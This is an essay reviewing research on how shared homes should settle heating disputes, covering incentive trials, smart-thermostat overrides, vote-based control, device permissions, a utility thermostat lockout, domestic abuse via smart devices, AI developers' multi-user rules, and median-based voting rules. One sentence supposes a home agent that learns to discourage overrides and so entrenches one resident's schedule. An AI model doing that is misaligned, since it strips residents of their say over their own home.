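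J-PAL's *Creating Incentives to Decrease Water Waste in Zambia* describes how researchers randomly assigned 1,282 households to different combinations of information and incentives. Half could enter a monthly lottery if they cut their water use by at least 30% from its recent average. One qualifying household in twenty won about $30, so qualifying was worth about $1.50 a month on average, compared with a typical water bill of $9.50. The researchers told both spouses about the lottery in a third of these households, only the wife in another third, and only the husband in the rest. When only one spouse was told, that spouse also collected any winnings in private.

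Price information alone had no effect. The lottery reduced water use by 6.1% when the researchers offered it to one spouse, and by 11.5% when that spouse didn't pay the bill. It made no difference whether the non-payer was the husband or the wife. Non-payers had gained nothing from saving water before the lottery, so they presumably had the most room to cut back.

This trial is closer to Ana's household than the Swiss trial is, because the free-riding happens within one home. However, married couples in Zambia differ from three renters, and people use most water separately, whereas they share a warm room. The trial suggests that knowing who pays is more useful than knowing the total. If an employer covered Ben's share of the heating as a home-working expense, Ben's requests would need more scrutiny than Ana's, and telling the whole household the price of gas would probably not change those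 requests.

### Smart thermostats and the people who override them

A smart thermostat lets residents program a schedule and change the temperature from a phone. Manufacturers have advertised savings of 10 to 23% on heating and cooling. Brandon, Clapp and colleagues tested such claims in two randomised trials with a total of 1,385 households in northern and central California (*The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, 2022). They recruited people in places such as malls and festivals and offered half of them a free, professionally installed smart thermostat, while the others kept their existing thermostats. About 73% of the homes offered one ended up with it. The researchers tracked gas and electricity use for 18 months, through the end of 2013, and used the random offer to estimate the thermostat's effect in homes that installed it.

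| | Saving engineers predicted | Measured change in use | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1.3% | −0.1% | −3.9% to +3.7% |
| Natural gas | 4.0% | +1.7% | −2.2% to +5.6% |

The predictions come from a technical manual for California, adjusted to the homes in the trials, and the intervals follow from the standard errors that Brandon and colleagues report. The gas result rules out the predicted 4% saving. The electricity result is too imprecise to rule out the predicted 1.3%, although Brandon and colleagues report that their most detailed model does. One exception to the null result was a 4% drop in electricity use on 18 days when the utility asked customers to cut back. Asking customers to cut back is different from letting a utility change the setpoint remotely, which raises questions about who has authority over the thermostat as well as how much energy is saved.

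The thermostats may have saved so little because residents often overrode their own schedules. In logs from 372 of the homes, they did so an average of 1.7 times a day, usually to make the house warmer in winter or cooler in summer. The scheduled heating setpoints were low, averaging just under 18 °C, about two degrees below what the US Department of Energy recommended.

It is less clear how far these overrides explain the result. The tenth of households that overrode most often used about a third more gas than the control group, but households that rarely overrode didn't save a measurable amount. Households that programmed more setpoints than the median used about 8% less gas. Brandon and colleagues caution that these comparisons aren't causal, because they group households by what each did after getting the device. People who program careful schedules may also save energy in other ways.

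The main gap in the data for shared homes is that the logs don't record who made each change, or even how many people in the household used the thermostat. Two housemates undoing each other's changes would therefore look the same as one person who kept adjusting the heat.

Brandon and colleagues compare overriding a schedule to not taking prescribed medicine. The comparison makes sense for someone living alone who sets a frugal schedule and then gives in to the cold, but it fits less well when one person sets the schedule for everybody. Ben programmed the heating in Ana's home, and the override button may be Ana's only say in the temperature. An agent that learned to discourage overrides could save energy by making Ben's schedule harder to challenge.

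The trials covered homeowners with central air conditioning, smartphones and fast internet, so they left out tenants. The thermostats dated from 2012, and some later models can tell when people are out. Brandon and colleagues argue that the trial thermostats had all the core features of current devices. The newer features would help most to avoid heating an empty house and would do little about disagreements between people at home.

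### How Thermovote turned votes into heat

Bills and thermostats influence what people ask for, but they don't settle whose request a shared room should follow. *Thermovote* (Erickson and Cerpa, 2012) let everyone in the room vote by phone or website on how warm they felt, rather than what temperature they wanted, because people were poor judges of the temperature they would find comfortable. Their estimates were typically off by 3.8 °F (about 2 °C), which is as large as the gap between Ana's 23 °C and Ben's 21 °C.

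The real-time version of the system repeated these steps every ten minutes:

1. It collected votes on a scale from −3 (cold) to 3 (hot), counting only each person's latest vote.
2. It averaged them.
3. It used Fanger's predicted mean vote, the standard comfort index, to work out how many degrees would cancel the average complaint. If the index predicted that people would feel neutral but their average vote was −1, the system looked for a temperature at which the index would read +1.
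4. It moved the setpoint to that temperature, unless the room was still on its way to the previous one.

Suppose the living room is at 20 °C. Ana votes −2, Ben votes −1 and Cleo, who feels fine, votes 0. The average is −1, so the controller turns the heating up. But Cleo would prefer a lower bill. If she votes 3 instead, the average becomes 0 and the setpoint doesn't change. Counting only each person's latest vote keeps repeated votes from adding up, but it doesn't prevent people from exaggerating, a problem that voting theory addresses. Averaging can also hide disagreement. If one person votes −3 and another votes 3, the average is 0, so the system responds as if both were comfortable.

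Erickson and Cerpa tested the system in winter with 39 people in a university building. The trial covered an administrative office and a graduate lab, which together had seven heating zones. The building kept its normal setpoints for the first week, then spent the second on a schedule that the researchers had corrected using the first week's votes. Three weeks of real-time voting followed, and then a five-month test.

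Real-time voting used 10.1% less energy than the normal setpoints. In surveys, 67% of occupants were satisfied with the corrected schedule and 100% with real-time voting. But the trial was small. If all 39 people answered and none was dissatisfied, the result is compatible with a true dissatisfaction rate of up to about 7%, and the limit could be higher if colleagues in the same room influenced each other's answers. The three arrangements were also tested one after another in the same rooms, with no comparison group, so changes in the weather or the novelty of voting could have affected how people felt.

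The building may also have been an easy case. Most of the occupants felt cool or cold at the normal setpoints of 22 to 23 °C. The main task with such a group is to find out that the room is too cold, and voting does that well. The trial gives less reason to expect that everyone would be satisfied in a room where one person is too cold and another is too hot.

### Who keeps losing

If the same people share a room every day, a rule for combining their preferences that seems reasonable once can fail the same person repeatedly. In *Exploring fairness in participatory thermal comfort control in smart buildings*, Shin, Yus and colleagues (2017) were the first to study this problem in systems where occupants vote on the temperature. They point out that the usual methods, including majority votes, means and medians, may be unfair to some participants.

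In Ana's home, the repeated losers would be Ana and Cleo. The median of the three requests, 16, 21 and 23 °C, is 21 °C, so the heating is set to Ben's preferred temperature every evening. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest requests before averaging, also gives 21 °C, because only Ben's request is left. If the three vote on whether to turn the heating up, Ana loses whenever Ben and Cleo are content with the current temperature. This can happen even if nobody is selfish. When preferences are stable, the people who lose repeatedly are those whose bodies or budgets differ most from the rest of the group.

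Shin and colleagues based their alternative on scheduling, the study of how a computer should choose which waiting job to run next. A good scheduler doesn't let one job wait forever while others keep overtaking it. The researchers adapted definitions of fairness from scheduling to room temperature, designed an aggregation method to satisfy them, and compared it with the usual methods in simulations. They did not test it on people, who might object to a cold evening even if the system would give them a warm one the next day.

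Ma (2023) also used a simulation, which compared five strategies for an HVAC system. One follows the majority, one drifts towards the outdoor temperature to save energy, one weighs costs and benefits for fairness, one combines these, and one holds the room at 23 °C. Ma scored each strategy on individual comfort, equal treatment and energy use. Measuring equality separately is sensible because average comfort can be high while one person is miserable. If Ben and Cleo were perfectly comfortable on all thirty evenings and Ana on none, the household would still score 67% for comfort.

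Thermovote couldn't easily have produced such a measure because Erickson and Cerpa stored the votes without identifying who had cast them, to protect privacy. That was a reasonable precaution, but nobody could later use the records to find out whether the same person had been cold all winter. A household controller needs some way to track who loses, perhaps a running total for each resident that only that resident and the agent can see.

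### Predicting comfort instead of asking

Voting takes effort. People in one room of the Thermovote trial cast 362 votes in ten days. People may tolerate that during an experiment at work, but the actors who improvised scenes with smart products soon grew tired of negotiating with their homes. A personal comfort model could spare residents most of this effort by predicting how each of them will feel.

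Wang, Tang and Schenato (2024) propose a control method of this kind for shared buildings. They argue that research on people in buildings has mostly focused on reducing energy use without fully considering each user's comfort, so they start from individual comfort and the differences between users. In principle, a controller with separate models for Ana and Ben could predict that 20 °C is much worse for Ana than for Ben, even on an evening when neither of them votes. It could also estimate who has been losing without collecting a vote every ten minutes, and exaggerated votes would have less influence on it.

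In the only comparison in these field trials between predicting how people feel and asking them, asking did better. Thermovote's corrected schedule, a simple form of prediction, used last week's votes to guess how people would feel at the same time of day this week. It satisfied 67% of occupants, against 100% for real-time voting. This result doesn't settle how well personal models would do, because the schedule learned from a single week and made one correction for each room instead of one for each person. Psychological research that Erickson and Cerpa cite also suggests that direct control makes people more satisfied. If so, part of the advantage of voting may come from the act of voting, and a better prediction wouldn't reproduce it.

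### From the office to the living room

Office workers in the Thermovote trial had no financial reason to vote for a cooler room, because they didn't pay for the heating and the university kept whatever the system saved. When people share a heating bill at home, voting for a warmer room also raises what the others pay. The Swiss and Zambian results suggest that some people would take advantage of this and many wouldn't, but those studies didn't involve voting.

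Colleagues can also complain to an employer or a building manager, and they leave the office at night. Ana lives in the home she finds too cold, and she has to get along with Ben and Cleo there.

A scale from cold to hot doesn't let people express concern about cost. In an office, that hardly matters to the people voting, because someone else pays for the heating. In the shared living room, Cleo would honestly vote "neutral" at 20 °C, and the controller couldn't detect that Cleo can't afford to keep the room that warm.

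## Who holds authority over heating systems and assistants in use

Home heating systems on sale today usually check whether the person giving a command has permission to give it, and if so they carry it out. They don't usually account for how much Ana minds the cold or whether Cleo can afford the gas. This design is cheap to build and its behavior is easy to predict, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on who holds the account.

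### Owners, members, guests and children

The Google Home app, which controls thermostats, cameras and other devices, gives each person one of two roles. An Admin can control every device, add or remove anyone, and delete the home from the app. A Member gets basic controls, to which an Admin can add two permissions. Google says "Settings" lets a Member control devices fully and edit household automations, while "Activity" lets a Member see the devices' history, which can go back two years for a thermostat. A child's account starts as a Member with both permissions off. Thermostat schedules presumably come under "Settings", though Google doesn't mention them by name.

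Suppose Ben is the Admin and invited Ana and Cleo as Members without access to Settings. Ana would need Ben's help to change an automation that turns the heating down at ten. Ben could make all three of them Admins, but any Admin can remove any other, so they would stay equal only if nobody used that power. If Ben moves out and removes himself from the home in the app, the others lose app access to a Nest thermostat that he set up.

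Amazon arranges access around a single account. Its owner can invite other adults, who get their own profiles and can manage the household's smart devices, but children's profiles can't receive invitations, according to Amazon's *About Sharing Your Alexa Experience in the Alexa App*. For families using Alexa+, the newer version of the assistant, Amazon suggests, as one option, registering all shared devices under one primary account, ideally the one that already has the most devices and routines. That saves work, but it also gives more power to the person who installed them, who in interviews often already had more control.

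Under Amazon's *Alexa Terms of Use*, last updated in May 2026, anyone who uses Alexa also agrees to the terms on behalf of everyone else who uses it under their account. If the account is Ben's, Ben has agreed on Cleo's behalf to Amazon's rules on voice recordings, which Cleo may never have seen.

Giving a command aloud often requires less authority than giving it through an app. Amazon's *Safety Information for Using Smart Home Devices with Alexa* warns that once a household has connected a device, "anyone speaking to Alexa can operate" it. Gemini for Home, which is replacing Google Assistant on Google's speakers, becomes available to everyone in the home once the household switches to it. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* explains how to limit which answers guests and children hear and who can search the camera history, but lists no similar limit for heating. The friend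 on the sofa might therefore be able to set the heating to 21 °C by voice, while Cleo, who lives there, can't edit the automation that lowers it again.

Thermostat makers differ in what they let people other than the owner do. The table compares the permissions described in Mysa's *Shared User Can't Add Devices or Change Home Settings* (updated August 2026), Siemens's instructions, and Bryant's *How to Share App Access with Your Household*.

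| System and role | Change the temperature now | Change the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Mysa, shared user | Yes | Often not, but can apply one that the owner saved |
| Siemens, guest | Yes, temporarily | No |
| Bryant, anyone with the household login | Yes | Yes |

Under the first two arrangements, Ana can change the temperature on any given evening, but the owner's schedule remains the default. If she turns the heating up on Monday, the schedule brings it back to 18 °C on Tuesday. Bryant's shared login avoids this problem by giving everyone the same powers, but it also means the household can't give a babysitter fewer.

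### When two people give opposite commands

None of these companies describes a procedure for weighing one resident's request against another's. Bryant comes closest, warning that any change one person makes will update the system for everyone else. In practice, the system follows the most recent command. If Ana asks for 23 °C at 19:00 and Cleo asks for 16 °C at 19:01, the setpoint is 16 °C until somebody changes it.

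The rule resembles the Thermovote system, which counts only each person's latest vote, but here only the latest vote from anybody counts. It rewards persistence and favours whoever goes to bed last, since nobody else will be up to reverse that person's choice. But everyone can understand it, and two people in the same room can usually see what is happening and talk about it. It works worst when one of them is changing the temperature by phone from somewhere else.

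Someone in the household can also lock a Nest Learning Thermostat by choosing a PIN and a temperature range, and people at the dial can then only choose temperatures within that range. But as Google's *Lock and unlock your Nest thermostat* explains, anyone who shares access through the app can still change the temperature or remove the lock, and the thermostat will follow its schedule even outside the locked range. Honeywell Home's *Can I lock my thermostat* explains that several Honeywell Home models can also still be controlled through the app when the screen is locked.

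If Ben locked the range at 18 to 20 °C, the friend on the sofa couldn't set the heating above 20 °C, but Ben's schedule could still heat the room to 23 °C. This kind of lock binds only people without app access, even though it might look like a household norm. A shared limit, such as the three housemates' agreement about temperatures after ten at night, would also have to apply to the schedule and the account holder.

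### Who people think should control what

*Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)* (He, Golla and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey that tested whether permissions like these match what people want. In it, 425 people in the United States imagined owning smart devices. Each participant considered one of 22 functions, such as playing music or deleting a door lock's log, and decided whether each of six people should be able to use it always, never or sometimes.

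Averaged over the functions, 93.5% of participants would always give a spouse access, compared with 18.1% for a visiting relative, 10.3% for a babysitter, 8.3% for an eight-year-old child and 0.7% for a neighbour. Answers also differed between functions of the same device. For a smart lock, 76.8% would never let others delete the log, but only 25.6% would never let them answer the door. From these results, He and colleagues conclude that permissions should depend on the function, the person and the context, rather than on the device alone.

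A rule like that could suit Ana's household better than a choice between Admin and Member. It might let any resident raise the temperature to 20 °C when someone is ill, but require all three to agree before anyone changes the schedule. Participants thought such contexts mattered. About half thought a person's recent use of a device might affect whether to allow them access, and some wrote that they would withdraw access from anyone who misused the device.

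The survey gives limited guidance on heating. He and colleagues recommend letting babysitters adjust the temperature, but the only heating function they asked about was viewing the last ten adjustments and who had made them. They included no appliances that use a lot of power, so they couldn't learn much about what people think when one person's command raises another's bill. Only about 19 people answered about each function, because the 425 participants were divided among 22 functions.

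None of the six people was a housemate, either. Participants who trusted their spouse with everything often said that partners in a marriage should be equal. Ana and Cleo could instead argue for equal access because they pay as much of the bill as Ben does. But every participant answered as the owner of the devices, so the results show how much access owners would be willing to give, not how much the people living with them think they should have. A survey of both members of a household might find that the other person is insulted by an arrangement the owner considers generous.

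### When the utility controls the thermostat

Some authority over the temperature lies outside the home. Electric utilities have to match supply to demand at every moment, because too much demand can damage equipment and cause long blackouts. O'Connor (2026) explains in *Electricity Demand Response*, a briefing for Colorado's legislature, that utilities can use prices, payments or public appeals to get customers to use less electricity or use it at other times. This is called demand response. A customer with a smart thermostat can let the utility adjust it when the grid is strained, in return for a credit on the bill.

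Customers can usually refuse an adjustment. In British Columbia, for instance, people enrolled in Google's Rush Hour Rewards scheme can override one by turning the thermostat, though Google warns that they may then earn no reward. The reward gives them a reason to cooperate but leaves the decision to the person in the room, who may know something the utility doesn't, for example that Ana has bronchitis.

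On Tuesday, 30 August 2022, Xcel Energy locked about 22,000 Colorado households out of their thermostats for hours. The company had declared an energy emergency after a power plant in Pueblo unexpectedly went offline while temperatures were above 90 °F (32 °C) and many people were running air conditioners. The affected customers belonged to AC Rewards, a voluntary programme that paid $100 for joining and $25 a year after that. The lockout affected a little under half of the programme's members, who numbered roughly 45,600 according to KNSI's *22000 colorado xcel energy customers lose control of thermostat* (2022).

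Tony Talarico, one of the people affected, tried to turn up the air conditioning at his partner's house in Arvada and found a message that the temperature was locked at 78 or 79 °F (about 26 °C). "Normally, when we see a message like that, we're able to override it," he told Denver7 (*Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*). He said he hadn't known that a lockout was possible. He thought an emergency meant a danger to life, such as a massive wildfire, and even a very rare lockout didn't "sit right" with the couple. Other customers reported indoor temperatures of up to 88 °F (31 °C).

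Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice president, replied that customers had chosen to join for the incentives and agreed to give up some control. He called the lockout briefly uncomfortable but very helpful, and said it was the first in the programme's six years.

The rule that allowed the lockout was public. The Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers' thermostats over 'energy emergency'* (2022) described it as allowing overrides except in energy emergencies, and Calma (2022), writing in The Verge, quoted Xcel's website on events that customers could not override. But companies have also advertised such programmes in much broader terms. On an enrolment page for AC Rewards, Xcel Energy promises "complete control" and the right to opt out of any event at any time. On *Get paid up to $125*, a sign-up page for Xcel's customers in Colorado and Minnesota, Google tells them that "you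 will always remain in control". Neither page is dated, so they may not show what people read before August 2022. But a customer who had read only wording like this would have good reason to feel misled by a lockout.

Xcel had reasonable grounds for what it did. Its customers had taken the money, and if demand had exceeded supply, a blackout could have left many people with no cooling at all, including people who had never joined the programme. A scheme that everyone abandons on the hottest day isn't much use as a reserve. But the override also protects people for whom the heat is dangerous, and a utility often won't know which homes they live in. Xcel could have kept the lock for most households and exempted anyone who reported a medical need, or allowed overrides at a much higher price. Either option would have saved somewhat less power, and the higher price would have been hardest on people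 like Cleo.

The dispute also shows that one customer's consent is little evidence of what the other people in the home want. Denver7 doesn't report whether Talarico or his partner had enrolled. Many systems require only one person to enrol. In British Columbia the participant must be the utility's account holder, and when ecobee (2020) introduced family accounts for its thermostats, it reserved enrolment in energy services for the owner. If Ben enrolled Ana's home in a winter version of AC Rewards, he would receive the $25. Even if he shared it, Ana would get about $8 a year for evenings that could make her cough worse.

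These programmes are likely to matter more in future, because Xcel expects a shortage of generating capacity and plans to meet it partly with demand response, according to O'Connor, who lists AC Rewards among Colorado's current programmes. McIlvennie (2024), in *Agency and Justice in the Smart Home*, argues that control over a home's energy depends on relationships between residents, utilities and others as well as on how much is automated, and that researchers should treat these outside parties as users of the system. The utility was one such user during the Colorado lockout, when only its instructions took effect.

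### When the landlord holds the account

A landlord may have good reasons to want some control. If the rent includes heating, tenants can run up a bill that the landlord pays. If tenants leave the home unheated in winter, the pipes may freeze. In Ana's home the tenants pay for the gas, so neither reason would justify a cap on the temperature, though the risk of frozen pipes might justify a minimum.

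The permissions in ordinary products would let a landlord go much further. Google's description of an Admin, the role with the highest authority in a household, doesn't require that person to live in the home. A landlord who kept that role could set the schedule, deny tenants the Settings permission, and see the thermostat's history and records of when people were home. A tenant could turn the dial, but only within whatever range the landlord had locked.

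Amazon's separate terms for managed buildings, the *Alexa Smart Properties Terms of Use*, distinguish the customer, who accepts the contract, from the "End Users", who speak to the devices. This distinction doesn't by itself give the End Users any say over the heating.

Tenants may also miss out on payments. If the landlord holds the utility account, the British Columbia rules would prevent the tenants from enrolling in their own name. The landlord might be able to enrol instead and collect the reward for making the tenants' home colder. McIlvennie found that access to technologies for shifting energy use was significantly related to whether people owned or rented, and to their income, race, age and disability. A programme that is voluntary for account holders may leave many of the people it affects without a choice.

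Authority can also stay with someone who has left. Mysa's shared users can't make themselves owners. The current owner has to remove the thermostat before a new owner can pair it. This is a sensible protection against theft, but if a previous tenant or a landlord's former agent installed the device, the present residents may have to find that person or ask the manufacturer for help before they can set their own schedule. A country's legal minimum temperature may limit what a landlord can do, but the account permissions don't enforce it.

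### Using the thermostat against someone

Some account holders are malicious, unlike those described so far, who were at worst thoughtless or stingy. In June 2018 Nellie Bowles reported in The New York Times on more than 30 interviews with victims of domestic abuse, their lawyers, shelter workers and emergency responders. One woman turned on her air conditioner, and it switched off without her touching it. The code for another woman's front door changed every day. Usually one partner had installed the devices and held the passwords.

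Interviews of this kind can't establish how common such abuse is, but they show a serious problem with a rule that the system obeys the account holder. If an abusive partner who has moved out lowers the heating to 12 °C at two in the morning, the command comes from the right account with the right password, and the system carries it out correctly. A better password wouldn't help, because the abuser is an authorized user.

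A rule based on location might help prevent this kind of abuse. Many of He and colleagues' participants didn't want people outside the house to change what devices do, but they made an exception for the owner and the owner's spouse, who are the people in a position to commit the abuse. A safer default would let anyone at the dial override a remote command and would identify the sender to everyone in the home. This would make it slightly harder for Cleo to turn down a heater that Ben had left on, which seems a small drawback.

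Taking away the abuser's access can be dangerous too. Google notifies people when an Admin removes them from a home. That is courteous to a former housemate, but it could alert a violent partner that someone is planning to leave. Bowles's sources likewise warned that an abuser who noticed a disabled device might become more violent. Companies therefore need a way for residents to regain control of the heating without alerting the abuser, even if they aren't the account holder or have no account.

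### What AI developers write about several users

When a home assistant runs on a general-purpose language model, the model developer's written rules also affect whom it obeys. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, in the version published in January 2026, allows for several users in one conversation. If the operator (the business that built the product) explains how much authority each user has, Claude should generally follow that. Different users may have authority over different matters, as in a human organisation. A company selling heating controllers could tell Claude that Cleo decides the monthly budget and that Ana can raise the temperature when ill.

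The constitution also forbids operators from turning Claude against users' basic interests, though they may restrict the help it gives. Whatever the operator wants, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere, and it should give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk. It should also consider the interests of people whose instructions it doesn't follow, such as the friend on the sofa. These protections would help Ana if the room became dangerously cold, but they don't settle whether it should be 19 or 21 °C on an ordinary evening.

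OpenAI's Model Spec, in its versions from late 2025, ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the developer who built the product, then the user's. When two instructions of equal rank conflict, the later one generally replaces the earlier. That makes sense for one person who has changed their mind. But if a smart speaker passed on Ana's and Cleo's requests as user messages without identifying who had spoken, the model could easily treat Cleo's request as a change of mind by Ana, and the last command would again win.

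Both documents leave most of the household's problem to the company that deploys the model. That company has to decide how to recognise who is speaking, whether the account holder outranks the others, and what to do when people of equal rank disagree. Researchers have begun to test how reliably models follow such a ranking once they are given one. The company may also have interests of its own. Google, for example, makes thermostats and signs their owners up for utilities' programmes. A company in that position could rank a utility's instruction above those of Ana, Ben and Cleo, and would then have to decide whether any of the three could refuse.

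## Rules for turning several preferences into one temperature

Even if Ana, Ben and Cleo all have full permission to set the heating, the controller needs a rule for when their requests differ. The simplest rules turn their three preferred temperatures, 23, 21 and 16 °C, into one.

### Median, mean and midpoint

The controller could choose a temperature as close as possible to all three requests, but the result depends on how it measures closeness. Minimising the total distance gives the median, 21 °C. Minimising the total squared distance gives the mean, 20 °C. Minimising the largest distance gives the midpoint between the highest and lowest requests, 19.5 °C.

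| Setpoint | Total distance | Total squared distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 °C (median) | 7 | 29 | 5 |
| 20 °C (mean) | 8 | 26 | 4 |
| 19.5 °C (midpoint) | 8.5 | 26.75 | 3.5 |

Lowering the temperature from 21 to 20 °C brings the room one degree closer to Cleo's request but one degree further from both Ana's and Ben's, so the total distance rises. Squaring makes one long distance count for more than several short ones. At 21 °C, Cleo's five-degree distance accounts for 25 of the 29 points, which is why the mean is closer to Cleo's request. The midpoint stays at 19.5 °C whatever Ben requests between 16 and 23 °C.

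The three rules belong to one family. Each picks the setpoint t that minimises

(|23 − t|^p + |21 − t|^p + |16 − t|^p)^(1/p),

where p is a number that the designer chooses. With p = 1 the answer is the median, and with p = 2 it is the mean. As p grows, the largest distance swamps the others and the answer approaches the midpoint. It gets there quickly: p = 3 already gives 19.6 °C.

The designer can also multiply each person's term by a weight, for example to give Ana's health more influence. If Ana counts three times as much as each of the others, the median rises to 23 °C and the mean to 21.2 °C. The midpoint stays at 19.5 °C, because the effect of any weight fades as p grows. A household therefore can't account for medical need by adding weights to the midpoint rule.

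### Combining values instead of temperatures

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022) used this family to combine people's values in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*. They aggregated how people rank their values and, separately, how much they think each action promotes or demotes each value. They call p the "ethical principle", where p = 1 is utilitarian and p = ∞ is egalitarian.

The utilitarian choice is the temperature that does the least total harm, so it depends on how much each degree away from a person's ideal hurts them. It is the median if every degree does the same harm, and the mean if discomfort grows with the square of the gap, as Mayr and Souza assumed in their model of heating bills. If a degree too cold hurts Ana more than a degree too warm hurts Cleo, the utilitarian choice may be none of the three.

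*Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on 795 residents of a Dutch municipality. The residents had divided 100 points among six energy policies and explained their choices, and the researchers used estimates of how each person ranked five values. With p = 1, cost-effectiveness and the preservation of nature tied for first. With p between 2 and 10, cost-effectiveness came first and nature second. In both cases, leadership, cooperation and self-determination tied for last. With p = ∞, the egalitarian consensus placed all five values in the exact middle of the ranking, so it gave no guidance about which mattered more.

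Lera-Leri and colleagues' other case compared how strongly 34 European countries preferred religiosity to permissiveness, on a scale where 0.5 means indifference. With countries weighted by population, p = 1 gave 0.444, a preference for permissiveness, while p = 3 gave 0.521 and p = ∞ gave 0.580, both preferences for religiosity. The last figure is halfway between Georgia's 0.94 and Czechia's 0.22. Georgia's small population made no difference because the weights have no effect at p = ∞.

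The p = ∞ rule is a questionable way to protect the worst-off, because it protects whoever holds the most extreme position, who may not be the person in greatest need. If Ben came to prefer 30 °C, the midpoint would move to 23 °C, though his need would be no greater than before.

The method returns a tie when applied to the household's own rankings. Health, comfort and thrift each come first for one person, second for another and third for the other, so every value of p puts all three in second place. Majority voting on the same rankings produced a cycle. The controller can get further by combining the three people's preferred temperatures, which differ along a single scale.

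### What happens if people exaggerate

Suppose the dial runs from 10 to 30 °C and the controller asks each person for a preferred temperature. Cleo wants 16 °C but reports 10. The mean falls from 20 to 18 °C and the midpoint from 19.5 to 16.5 °C, both closer to the 16 °C Cleo wants. The median stays at 21 °C.

*Strategy-proof Thermal Comfort Voting in Buildings* (Zhang, Lam and Wang) gives a similar example with three occupants who want 23, 25 and 26 °C. The mean is 24.7 °C, and the first occupant can lower it to 24 °C by asking for 21, but the median stays at 25 °C. The paper shows that the median also resists false votes on a scale from cold to hot. Cleo's false vote of 3 let her block extra heating under Thermovote's averaging, but with Ana at −2 and Ben at −1, it leaves the median at −1.

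Ana and Ben can exaggerate too. Under the mean rule, Ana would report 30 and Cleo 10. Ben, who wants 21 °C, would then report 23, because the mean of 30, 23 and 10 is 21. Nobody could then gain by changing their report. The household ends up at the median preference, but Ben has had to guess what the others would report, and the controller has learned almost nothing about what Ana and Cleo want. An agent that later used those reports to predict their comfort would be relying on inaccurate data.

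When people vote strategically, the mean doesn't always give the same temperature as the median. *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* (Renault and Trannoy, 2005) shows that strategic voting under a weighted average leads to a single outcome, given by a median formula. For three equal voters on this dial, it is the median of their three true ideals and two fixed points, 16.7 and 23.3 °C. Those are the means when one or two people report 30 and the rest report 10. If Ana wanted 25 °C and Ben 24 °C, both would report 30, Cleo would report 10, and the room would be at 23.3 °C. The median rule would give 24 °C, so Cleo does slightly better under the mean.

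Renault and Trannoy see a possible advantage in averaging, which protects a minority if the minority has enough weight or if the majority's choice is bad enough for it. They find that when the average taste lies in the middle of the scale, strategic voting in a large group moves the outcome by roughly a fifth of the scale, or four degrees on a dial with a 20-degree range, while the median could lie anywhere.

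### Why the median rewards honesty

The median's resistance to exaggeration depends on the shape of people's preferences. A preference is single-peaked if it has one best option and the others get steadily worse in each direction from it. The University of Edinburgh's lecture slides *(Approximate) Mechanism Design on Restricted Domains* (2026) introduce the idea with a thermostat. If Ana's peak is 23 °C, Ana prefers 22 °C to 21 °C and 24 °C to 25 °C. Ana could prefer 21 °C to 25 °C or the reverse, because they lie on opposite sides of the peak.

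With such preferences, the median rule is strategy-proof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting the temperature they want. Ana would like a warmer room, but any report above 21 °C leaves the median unchanged, and a report below 21 °C makes the room colder. The reverse holds for Cleo, who would like a cooler room, and Ben already has the temperature he wants.

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that, with an odd number of voters, the median is also the option that majority voting selects. Ana and Ben choose 21 °C over anything cooler, and Ben and Cleo choose it over anything warmer. With an even number of people there may be two medians, and Weymark (2011) explains in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* that Black let one person break the tie.

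*On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) identifies which other rules are strategy-proof, meaning that, like the median, they give no one a reason to misreport their preferred temperature. A rule that treats all voters alike and lets any temperature on the dial win if people want it is strategy-proof exactly when it takes the median of the n real requests and n − 1 temperatures fixed in advance. Economists call the fixed temperatures phantom votes, and a rule for three housemates needs two of them.

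| Phantom votes | Result for 23, 21 and 16 °C | What the rule amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 30 °C | 21 °C | The ordinary median |
| 10 and 10 °C | 16 °C | The lowest request wins |
| 30 and 30 °C | 23 °C | The highest request wins |
| 20 and 20 °C | 20 °C | 20 °C, unless all three want it warmer or all three want it cooler |

The rule in the last row is probably the most useful for a household. Ana, Ben and Cleo could agree on a healthy default temperature and let the controller depart from it only when all three want it warmer or all three want it cooler, so nobody would have a reason to exaggerate their preference.

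Honesty has a price, though. Weymark shows that if a strategy-proof rule never picks an option that everyone likes less than some alternative, it can use only people's peaks. It has to ignore how strongly they feel. The controller may know that Ana's peak is 23 °C, but it can't act on Ana's report that 18 °C is unbearable, because a rule that did so would reward anyone who called 18 °C unbearable.

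The household can still account for need, because Moulin also described strategy-proof rules that give some voters more power than others. Based on a doctor's letter, the household could agree that Ana may always insist on up to 20 °C and that the median applies otherwise. If Ben wanted 17 °C instead of 21, the median would be 17 °C, and Ana could raise it to 20. The rule can't determine from the nightly requests who deserves that power.

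Real preferences over temperature may also fail to be single-peaked. Suppose Ana dislikes 18 °C because it costs money and still makes her cough. If the room can't be properly warm, she would rather turn the heating off and go to bed with a hot-water bottle. If the others ask for 18 and 10 °C and Ana honestly asks for 23 °C, the median is 18 °C. If she lies and asks for 10 °C, the median drops to 10 °C and the heating is turned off, which she prefers.

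The median rule has a further weakness even when preferences are single-peaked. Its strategy-proofness protects people who report what they want, but doesn't ensure that they will, because honesty is always a best choice but may not be the only one. Nunez and Xefteris, in *Implementation via approval mechanisms*, point out that if everyone reports the same option, no single person can change the median, whatever that option is. If all three people had got into the habit of entering 16 °C, Ana could enter 23 °C one evening and the median would still be 16 °C.

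### When the options don't lie on one line

A household has more to decide than one temperature. Suppose the three can afford only one improvement this winter: warm evenings, warm mornings or a better window.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Evenings | Mornings | Window |
| Ben | Mornings | Window | Evenings |
| Cleo | Window | Evenings | Mornings |

Evenings beat mornings by two votes to one, mornings beat the window, and the window beats evenings. These preferences aren't single-peaked under any ordering of the options, because the middle option would have to be nobody's last choice, and each of the three is somebody's last choice.

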